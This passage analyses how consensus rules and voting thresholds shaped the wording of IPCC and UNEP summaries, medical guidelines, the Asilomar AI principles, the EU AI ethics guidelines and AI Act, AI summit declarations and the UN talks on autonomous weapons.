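None of these studies compares voting rules, so high thresholds may still weaken some recommendations. The results also fit another suspected effect, a preference for the status quo. *Therapeutic management of axial spondyloarthritis*, a Spanish guideline on inflammatory arthritis of the spine, allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence when the statement reflects "widely accepted standards of care". Doctors can easily agree to strongly recommend what they already do, so a consensus rule may produce more confident wording about familiar practices than about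 new ones.

### Seventeen votes out of seventeen

A unanimous vote gives little evidence of how a panel reached agreement. *Handheld Ultrasound* (Dietrich, Blaivas and colleagues, 2026) presents seven recommendations on pocket-sized scanners. The panel had set a threshold of 80%, or 14 of its 17 members, but all 17 voted for every recommendation.

The panel members may simply have agreed, but the procedure could also explain the result. Two authors drafted the recommendations, drawing partly on earlier position papers, and the panel revised them by email three times until nobody had a substantive objection. In practice, the panel worked by consensus, and the 80% threshold did not affect the outcome. The organisers had chosen members partly for their earlier work on similar guidelines, which Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the result. The vote was not anonymous, which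 could have discouraged a lone dissenter.

The recommendations were also general by design, setting out principles for using the scanners without endorsing particular products. One asks ultrasound societies to promote training and access in underserved regions, which few specialists would oppose. But another, which lists specific security measures for personal phones and tablets, including encryption and automatic logout, also won 17 votes.

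Only the first draft and the emailed comments could show whether the need for agreement had made any of the seven vaguer.

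## Climate and environment summaries before and after government approval

Medical panels rarely publish their drafts, so readers can seldom see how the need for agreement affected the wording. But researchers have compared drafts of summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with the versions that governments approved.

In each round of assessment, three groups of scientists write long reports on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. A fourth report, the synthesis, combines their findings. Each report has a summary for policymakers that is about 30 pages long. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) traces how sentences and figures from these summaries reach ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations.

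### How governments approve a summary

Approval has four steps:

1. Scientists draft the summary and send it to governments once the full report is complete.
2. Governments send back written comments.
3. The scientists revise the draft in response.
4. Delegates and scientists meet and go through the new draft one sentence at a time, until nobody objects.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when delegates object to a sentence at the final meeting. The scientists explain it or suggest another version. If a few countries are still unhappy, they join the scientists in an informal "huddle". If many are, they form a contact group, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that also fails, governments can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

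The summary must be consistent with the full report, and the scientists judge whether a proposed change meets this requirement. A government can therefore get a finding softened or removed much more easily than reversed. Even attempts to soften a finding can fail. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the statement that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, for example by dropping "very", but the approved summary kept the phrase. Most AI principles do not summarise a report, so no body of findings limits what their negotiators can write.

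A country that objects alone also risks being singled out. In 1995 Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Scientists have some leverage too. In 2014 delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but became more cooperative after its authors threatened to resign.

### Longer summaries

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The four from 2007 grew from an average of 5,572 words to 7,270, and the four from 2013 and 2014 from 8,309 to 10,518. These counts exclude figures and tables.

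Bargaining theory predicts that a text may grow when everyone has to accept all of it, because each member can ask for something. A dispute over the 2023 synthesis shows how this can happen without making the text vaguer. India, China and others wanted the summary to state that 58% of historical carbon dioxide emissions came before 1990 and 42% after. New Zealand, the United States and Australia wanted it to stress how much emissions had accelerated since 1990. The scientists confirmed that both figures were accurate, and the governments agreed to include both.

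Extra length can be harmful, however. The 2022 summary on limiting climate change grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted to make its messages harder to spread.

Mach and colleagues traced every change in one summary, the 2014 text on impacts and adaptation. They counted 886 changes: 598 in the scientists' revised draft before the final meeting, and 288 from the meeting. They assigned each change up to two purposes. The table shows the most relevant purposes as shares of all the purposes assigned at each stage.

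| Purpose of the change | Before the meeting | At the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

Changing the degree of qualification accounted for 5% of purposes overall. Because a change could have two purposes, this corresponds to 89 of the 886 changes, or about one in ten. The figure does not separate added qualifiers from removed ones. Some softened claims may also have been classified under "emphasis" or "balance". Together, the three categories account for 23% of the purposes at the meeting.

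Most of the editing therefore had other aims. But the count gives every change the same weight, so a hedge on a central finding counts the same as a clearer caption. The classification, unlike the word counts, also depends on the judgement of insiders. Three of the four authors, including the main coder, had edited the report. They knew the reasons for the changes better than outsiders could, but they also had a motive to see the changes as improvements. The fourth author, who had not edited the report, checked the coding.

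The 598 early changes may reflect government influence, because the scientists made them after reading governments' written comments. These comments often reveal what a country will refuse to accept, and De Pryck notes that scientists look for such "red lines" and may censor themselves as a result.

### Are approved summaries harder to read?

Barkemeyer and colleagues (2016) measured the readability of the summaries with Flesch Reading Ease, which gives higher scores to texts with shorter sentences and words. They concluded that the summaries were harder to read than tabloids, quality newspapers and scientific media, and that approval often made them even harder.

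Mach and colleagues disputed this. They repeated the calculation without text from figures and tables, and without the references to chapters of the full report, which are mostly strings of numbers. By this measure, four of the eight summaries became easier to read during approval and four did not. They also used a different comparison, professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment. Four IPCC summaries had Flesch scores similar to these, and the other four scored notably lower.

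They then applied five more measures of language. After approval, the links between ideas were more explicit in most of the summaries, which can lengthen sentences and so lower the Flesch score. Five of the eight used more concrete words than before. But all except one remained considerably more abstract than the professionally edited texts.

Mach and colleagues had good reason to remove the references, since people don't read lists of chapter numbers as prose. The two groups' other conclusions are mostly compatible, because a summary can be both harder to read than a newspaper and about as hard as another scientific assessment. Neither analysis measures vagueness, and a sentence such as "We must act soon" is very easy to read but commits nobody to anything specific.

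### What happened to sensitive passages

Mach and colleagues also looked at passages that participants had described as politically sensitive. Most of them grew.

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions and climate targets | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
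| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the aim of the UN climate convention | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation | Limiting climate change, 2014 | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the aim of the UN climate convention | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |

The summary on limiting climate change also lost figures showing emissions by region or by countries' income. Mach and colleagues count three lost figures, and Hughes counts four.

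These figures had become part of a dispute over who should cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission limits only for developed countries, and in 2014 governments were negotiating its successor, the Paris Agreement. Many developed countries wanted to reconsider the division between developed and developing countries and group countries by income instead. Some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep the old division. Opponents of the income groups feared that negotiators would use the summary against them. A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement, and the governments deleted the figures and the related text.

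The draft, the recorded dispute and the deletion clearly show an omission, but the consensus rule may not have caused it. Most IPCC members are developing countries, and nobody voted on the figures, so a majority may have opposed them. If so, the figures would have failed under simple majority rule too.

The two boxes on the climate convention show that the rule does not determine the outcome by itself. Both dealt with the convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. After long discussion, governments made one a third longer and approved it. Later the same year, they deleted the other. Mach and colleagues suggest that the mood of a meeting and how it is chaired also matter.

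Deletion was unusually common in two of the eight summaries. Governments and scientists removed 47 words for every 100 they added in the 2007 summary on impacts, and 33 in the 2014 summary on limiting climate change. In the other six, they removed between 7 and 17. Participants described both approval meetings as especially tense. The tension may have led to the deletions, but Mach and colleagues point out that the scientists may also have rewritten the drafts heavily beforehand, which would have left delegates with unfamiliar text and added to the tension.

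### Solar and wind power in 2023

In March 2023 governments met in Switzerland to approve the summary of the latest synthesis. On the second-to-last evening, Denmark asked to add that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records that Norway and Germany supported the addition and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it. The scientists instead proposed a sentence saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than moving to low-emission ones. India and Brazil objected that this ignored the difficulties of changing, but the governments approved the sentence.

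The approved sentence is vaguer about costs than Denmark's. A government that expects fossil fuels to remain cheaper at home can accept it without changing its plans. But Denmark's sentence was not in the draft, so governments failed to add a sharper claim rather than weakening one the scientists had made. The scientists may have offered the softer version to satisfy Saudi Arabia, or because it matched the full report better.

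The rest of the paragraph is more specific and refers to "sustained decreases" in the cost of solar power, wind power and batteries, according to Climate Home News' *Governments battle over carbon removal and renewables in IPCC report*. The paragraph does not mention carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from sources such as power plants. The Bahamas had wanted the text to make clear that carbon capture was not getting cheaper in the same way, while Saudi Arabia had wanted it to call carbon capture and removal unavoidable.

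Two other disputes at the meeting suggest that it is easier to defend a sentence in the draft than to add something new. India asked to delete a statement that carbon dioxide levels were higher in 2019 than at any time in at least two million years. Nineteen countries spoke against the deletion, and the sentence stayed unchanged. France proposed adding a figure that showed how emissions lead to warming. Fifteen countries supported France, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed the figure, and it was left out. Counting France, 16 of the 19 countries that took a position (84%) wanted the figure, enough to pass a 75% threshold. However, most of the 135 countries registered for the meeting took no recorded position.

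Participants also defended old wording because governments had already accepted it. When Kenya asked to restore a phrase about how much people with the highest economic status contribute to emissions, the United States replied that the existing sentence repeated language agreed after long discussion the year before. Such repetition arises partly because the synthesis is meant to combine earlier reports, so it would probably be common under any voting rule.

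### Who is there to object

A country can block a sentence only if its delegates are in the room, and participation is very uneven. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the five synthesis meetings Hughes examined, 104 sent an average of one delegate. A lone delegate could not be in the main hall and a contact group at once. In the meetings on the three main reports of 2021 and 2022, India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the European Union and its members together made 59% of the recorded interventions.

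Long meetings make this worse. The 2023 session ended two days late, and by the last night many delegates from developing countries had gone home because they could not change their travel plans. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes the same problem at the session where governments agreed on the outlines of the next reports, which ended more than 30 hours late without many of the smallest delegations. Delegates who leave an IPCC meeting lose a veto, a different effect from dropout in a Delphi study, which can change the percentage of support.

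The veto can be valuable to poorer countries that do attend, because scientists from a small group of mostly rich countries write much of each summary. In the 1990s, one draft included calculations that put a higher monetary value on a human life in developed countries than in developing ones. Developing countries refused to accept this, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session to finish the summary.

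### Antarctic ice and agreement among scientists

The need for agreement can affect an assessment before governments see it. The 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea levels by several metres, and models at the time could not reliably simulate how quickly it might break up.

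In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised this treatment, arguing that the pursuit of consensus focuses attention on expected outcomes, whose numerical estimates then become fixed in policymakers' minds. Policymakers also need to know about more extreme possibilities, which a search for consensus may play down.

The summary warned that larger rises were possible, but the scientists left out a number for a reason unrelated to politics. A reader who remembered only the range would have underestimated the risk. Ending government approval would not have solved this, because the problem arose from what scientists were willing to state together.

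### A summary that governments did not approve

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a similar procedure for its Global Environment Outlook, a broad assessment published roughly every five years. In October 2025, governments spent five days trying to approve the summary of the seventh Outlook and failed, for the first time since the series began in 1997. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no such approval step.

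Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to meeting minutes described in eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*. Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment, said in a BBC News interview republished by the Nigerian radio station Kapital FM that a few countries had "hijacked the process". He said the United States joined only at the end, by teleconference, to say that it disagreed with most of the report. Softening a few sentences could hardly have met that objection. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, regretted the outcome but defended countries' right to disagree.

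UNEP published the full report in December 2025 without a summary approved by governments. The report is more than 1,200 pages long and was written by 287 experts from 82 countries, according to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*. Its specific claims remained despite the objections, including an estimate that changing how the world produces energy and food, handles waste and manages finance would bring benefits of about $20 trillion a year by 2070.

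At the UN Environment Assembly that month, governments could not agree how to refer to the Outlook. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) reports that they left the Outlook out of their decision on UNEP's strategy, although ministers welcomed its launch in a separate declaration.

### Does approval bind governments?

Supporters of line-by-line approval say it gives governments "ownership" of the findings. A country that has accepted a sentence will find it harder to dispute later in climate negotiations. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, used this argument in 2009, reminding world leaders that their own governments had approved its latest report. Campaigners have also cited the summaries in court, partly because governments have approved them.

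Approval binds governments only loosely. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming but stated for the record that it did not endorse all the report's findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text that would have "welcomed" the report. UNEP's strategy does not mention the unapproved Outlook, perhaps because reports without approval have even less influence, but the governments that disliked its content might have resisted any mention of it even if it had been approved.

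Another defence is that approval leaves the full report intact, since governments do not rewrite it sentence by sentence. QUNO's *IPCC 58th Session*, an account by the Quaker United Nations Office, which attends as an observer, says that even the longer version of the 2023 synthesis was subject to approval but not debate. After the dispute of 2014, scientists published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, and one of them posted the deleted text about international cooperation on a personal blog, so anyone who wanted the missing material could find it.

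The scientists Hughes interviewed thought that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter of the full report. In 2014 governments removed the summary's references to the relevant parts of the full report, so a reader of the summary would not know that anything was missing. Governments also have some influence over the full report, because they approve its outline before the scientists start writing. De Pryck reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" at that stage.

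The argument about ownership also applies only to the sentences that remain in the approved summary. In 2014, some governments deleted the figures on emissions by income because those figures might have influenced the negotiations over the Paris Agreement. Other countries could not use the summary's approval to hold those governments to the findings they had kept out.

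## How AI principles were agreed by experts and governments

Unlike climate summaries, most AI principles are not based on a scientific report, so only the other participants can stop someone from softening or deleting a sentence.

### Asilomar and the 90% threshold

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought AI researchers and industry leaders to a conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they arrived at 23 principles:

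1. The organisers collected published views on how to manage AI, looked for overlap and turned the result into a list of principles.
2. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily.
3. At the conference, small groups discussed the list. They added principles, improved others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
4. All the participants were asked which versions they supported, and the organisers kept the principles with at least 90% support.

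Much of the filtering may have happened before the vote. A divisive proposal could drop out in the first step, when the organisers were looking for overlap.

The institute's account does not include the rejected versions or the level of support for each, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold favoured general wording over specific wording. The threshold could easily have had that effect. For example, if 80 of 100 participants supported a ban on autonomous weapons and 95 supported avoiding an arms race in them, only the second, more general version would have passed.

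The principle that passed at Asilomar was "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter with a more specific demand, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. An open letter needs no approval threshold, because people who disagree don't sign. But the institute's account of Asilomar doesn't mention anyone proposing a ban there, so there is no proof that the threshold kept one out.

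Another principle, Capability Caution, reads, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..." Two signatories interpreted it in opposite ways. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the literal claim but thought it implied that superhuman AI was an imminent danger, which he considered a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted researchers to assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and to prepare for it.

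A research funder who followed Weld would pay for retraining workers, and one who followed Yampolskiy would pay for controlling very powerful systems. Both could cite the principle, but strictly it supports neither, because declining to assume a limit is different from assuming there is none. Still, it is more open than most vague principles about the disagreement among researchers.

The threshold is only one possible reason for the general wording. The organisers chose whom to invite, and a one-sentence principle leaves little room for detail. Gizmodo reports that the participants' discussions were often contentious, so they were not simply like-minded. Some of the principles they approved sound demanding. For example, systems that improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but the principle does not name any measures.

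Once a group has agreed on such a text, others can adopt it without reopening the debate. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution drafted six years after the conference, reproduces all 23 principles and expresses support for them. It reports that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed them. Those figures are weak evidence of how widely experts agreed, because they do not include people who read the principles and chose not to sign.

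### The European expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator at the Commission, describes the group's rules. The group had to adopt its documents by consensus and would vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, and the group adopted the guidelines without a vote. The consensus applied to the document as a whole, and its first page notes that members do not necessarily agree with every statement.

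The group published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and released the final text, with several parts changed, in April 2019.

| Subject | December draft | April text |
|---|---|---|
| What makes AI trustworthy | Two components: an ethical purpose, which included obeying the law, and technical robustness | Three components: lawful, ethical and robust |
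| Ethical principles | Five, including beneficence ("do good") | Four, without beneficence |
| Conflicts between principles | No separate section | A section on trade-offs |
| Possible long-term risks, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) | A separate passage | A footnote recording that members disagreed |

Some of these changes made the text clearer. Commenters had complained that the draft confused law with ethics, so a small task force separated them. Others had asked what to do when principles conflict. Under the new section, a system should not go ahead "in that form" if no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

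The best-known complaint about the guidelines is that the group dropped the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had the task of defining them. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

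Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account. She said the head of DigitalEurope, an industry association, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. The head of DigitalEurope declined to comment.

The published drafts don't show when this happened. The December draft already listed these subjects under the heading "critical concerns", so the group may have dropped the stronger label before the public saw any text. The April text still lists covert AI, tracking individuals, scoring citizens and autonomous weapons as concerns.

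The guidelines describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to balancing, so Metzinger slightly overstated his case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. In his own slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, he acknowledged that in some situations no trade-off may be acceptable. But the guidelines don't identify any particular use of AI as such a situation. A city that wants to score its citizens can therefore call scoring a manageable concern while its critics call it a violation of dignity.

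#### Was it the rule or the membership?

Smuha argues that the consensus rule protected the text, because no group of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Metzinger instead calls the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in his slides. According to the slides, 23 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry members, half the group, by including lobbying associations as well as companies.

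These numbers make it hard to blame the consensus rule for the loss of the red lines. A simple majority would have required 27 of the 52 votes, so the 26 members from outside industry could not have passed the red lines if all 26 industry members had opposed them. The red lines might have passed if industry had been divided, and Bergmann, who helped to write them, worked for a company, but nobody can tell without a recorded vote.

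Industry membership does not explain every deletion. Smuha reports that disagreements about AGI and the principle of beneficence often did not follow the lines between stakeholder groups. The group argued about AGI until the last hour of its last meeting. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage on long-term risks stayed. A threat to leave can work like a veto when a group wants everyone's signature. But the passage might also have lost a vote, because the footnote that replaced it describes some members as concerned about AGI and similar risks and "many others" as doubtful.

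In June 2019 the same group, under the same rule, produced policy recommendations that were firmer than its earlier guidelines. It asked governments to explore binding rules on the critical concerns, and to consider making traceability, audits and advance oversight compulsory for AI systems that could greatly affect people's lives. The members may have found it easier to agree on these requests because they were now advising governments on regulation, whereas the Commission had first asked them for voluntary guidelines.

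The guidelines are also more detailed than most AI principles. They turn four principles into seven requirements and then into a list of questions for developers. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes Metzinger as calling the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also "the best in the world on the subject". The experts reached consensus on a long and practical text, but it did not rule out named uses of AI.

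### Prohibitions in the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers later turned part of Metzinger's list into law. The European Commission says the guidelines' seven requirements guided its work on AI legislation, which led to the AI Act of 2024. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

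| Proposed red line | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harmful treatment |
| Identifying people by their faces | Bans police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people |
| AI that conceals what it is | Requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
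| Autonomous weapons | Does not cover military uses |

The EU AI Act could pass without consensus. The European Parliament decides by majority, and member states can approve such a law if at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, agree. In March 2024 the Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Support was 92% excluding abstentions, which would have met the 90% threshold used at Asilomar, and 85% including them, which would not.

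All 27 governments had backed the text the month before, but this does not show that a consensus rule would have produced the same law. A government that others can outvote has a reason to bargain for exceptions and then accept the result, whereas one with a veto can hold out for more.

The comparison with the guidelines is imperfect for other reasons. Lawmakers have to write rules that courts can enforce, while the experts were writing voluntary advice. The lawmakers also finished five years later, when AI was far more prominent in politics. Europe was able to agree on named prohibitions in the Act, but it is unclear whether the voting rule made the difference.

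### Declarations that countries can choose to sign

Declarations from international AI summits follow a looser rule. A country that dislikes the text can decline to sign, and the others can still adopt it. But the host wants important countries to sign, which gives those countries influence over the wording.

| Summit | Who signed | Main commitments on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Recognise a risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and cooperate in studying it |
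| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, and 16 companies initially made separate pledges | Companies set risk thresholds and do not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Note the earlier voluntary commitments and continue work on transparency |
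| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | Support voluntary initiatives, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI |

The Seoul pledges describe when a company must stop, although each company sets its own thresholds. The Paris and New Delhi declarations contain nothing comparable.

The United Kingdom and the United States, which did not sign the Paris declaration, had different concerns. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. More specific wording might have won over the United Kingdom but made the text even less attractive to the United States. Vague wording therefore does not always gain signatures,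 even when signing has few consequences for a government.

A year later both countries signed in New Delhi. The broad support fits the idea that a general text is easier to accept, but the summits' focus had also changed. Bletchley Park focused on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Paris gave more attention to jobs, energy use and public benefit, and New Delhi to access and economic development. One would expect the later agendas to produce less text on catastrophic risk under any adoption rule. A fair test of the rule's effect would need successive drafts from the same summit, with a record of who asked for each change.

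### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

At least a partial record of this kind exists for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2013 governments agreed to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that now has 128 parties, which make decisions by consensus.

Governments' proposals on autonomous weapons, listed in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, range from a binding treaty to no further legal measures. In 2019 governments managed to agree on guiding principles. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, these affirmed that the law of armed conflict still applies and that humans keep responsibility for decisions to use the weapons. The first point repeats existing law.

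In 2023 governments asked a group of experts from the member states to go further and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore describe possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it over more than two years, so readers can compare versions.

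#### What disappeared from the experts' report

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows what the draft contained in July 2026 and what had already been removed. The ICRC urged governments to preserve the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, describe what happened to the draft in September.

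| Provision | When it disappeared |
|---|---|
| Use the weapons only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Between December 2025 and July 2026 |
| Make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | September 2026 |
| Have humans review targets that AI has identified before an attack | September 2026 |
| Take ethical considerations into account | September 2026 |
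| References to the design and development of the weapons | September 2026 |
| Apply international law in general, not just the law of armed conflict | September 2026 |

The ICRC explains the first of these specific safeguards with the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus can be a lawful target while soldiers are using it but, unlike a tank, it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes.

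On 4 September, Human Rights Watch asked governments, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to keep the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By early the next morning, the text contained none of these requirements. According to the Post's sources, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. The session was closed, with UN cameras off and civil society observers outside.

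A public statement by Austria supports the account given by the Post, which relied on documents and three unnamed people, and by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate says that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were deleted. The case is therefore unusually good evidence that a text was weakened between draft and adoption. The earlier text was more specific, the objectors are known, and other governments widely supported the provisions they removed.

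The remaining text was closer to existing commitments. The adopted report requires human control and judgement to the extent that the law does. Russia had argued that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. A Pentagon directive from 2023 already required "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. Russia and the United States could thus accept the text with little change to their policies.

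The report still achieved a shared description of what counts as an autonomous weapon, a question that had divided governments for years. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) gives a precise draft of this description, which covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the parameters for the target. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Human Rights Watch, despite its criticism, thought they were a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

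Some governments also protected themselves without changing the text. At the closing session, Turkey asked the United Nations to record its view that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data.

#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In November 2026 the parties met to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, a separate treaty attached to the convention. The successive wordings below come from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a writer at Lex International, which supports a treaty.

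| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
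| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each change to the wording left governments with more options. The original sentence would have committed them to a treaty. By Saturday morning, it allowed for a treaty, a voluntary code or nothing. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the last change in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The experts now have until 2028 to draft a text, and governments will then decide its legal status.

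A different voting rule might have changed the result. In September, 70 of the 128 parties (55%) supported negotiations, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. That would have been enough under a simple majority rule but not under a 75% threshold. In November, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cited a new count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties, they would be 77% of the total, enough to meet the 75% threshold. But some may not be parties, since the September count included six states that were not, and a state that is open to negotiations would not necessarily vote for them.

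Judging by these figures, the consensus rule very probably prevented the majority from including the word "negotiate". Its effect on the weapons themselves is less clear. The United States and Russia are developing autonomous weapons, and a treaty that they refuse to join would not bind them. Supporters of a treaty made concessions to keep both countries participating, and might have made some of them under majority rule too. None of the objectors named in these accounts is a weak state, so it is unclear from this case how much of their influence came from the veto and how much from military strength.

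Supporters could still take the subject to another forum. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments that they had another procedural option if consensus failed. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions outside the convention. Both treaties contain clear prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

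People judge the November decision partly by what they compare it with. Thöni called it a "significant step forward", since governments had only discussed the subject until then. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

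### Specific practices that nearly every expert supported

Experts can sometimes agree on specifics when they don't have to negotiate. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of them rated a list of 50 practices.

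On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices won 98% support:

- assessing risks before releasing a model
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of models
- restricting how people can use a model
- having people attack a model to find its weaknesses
- monitoring how people use it
- reviewing research internally before publishing it

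All seven would have passed the Asilomar threshold easily. They also name things a company either does or does not do, unlike a principle such as "AI should be safe". A high threshold therefore does not have to produce vague text when experts already agree on something specific.

Agreement on a single document combining all seven practices would be harder to reach. If all 51 people rated every practice, 98% support means that one person withheld agreement from each. If it was a different person each time, 44 people (86%) would accept the whole document, so it would fail a 90% threshold that each practice would pass separately.

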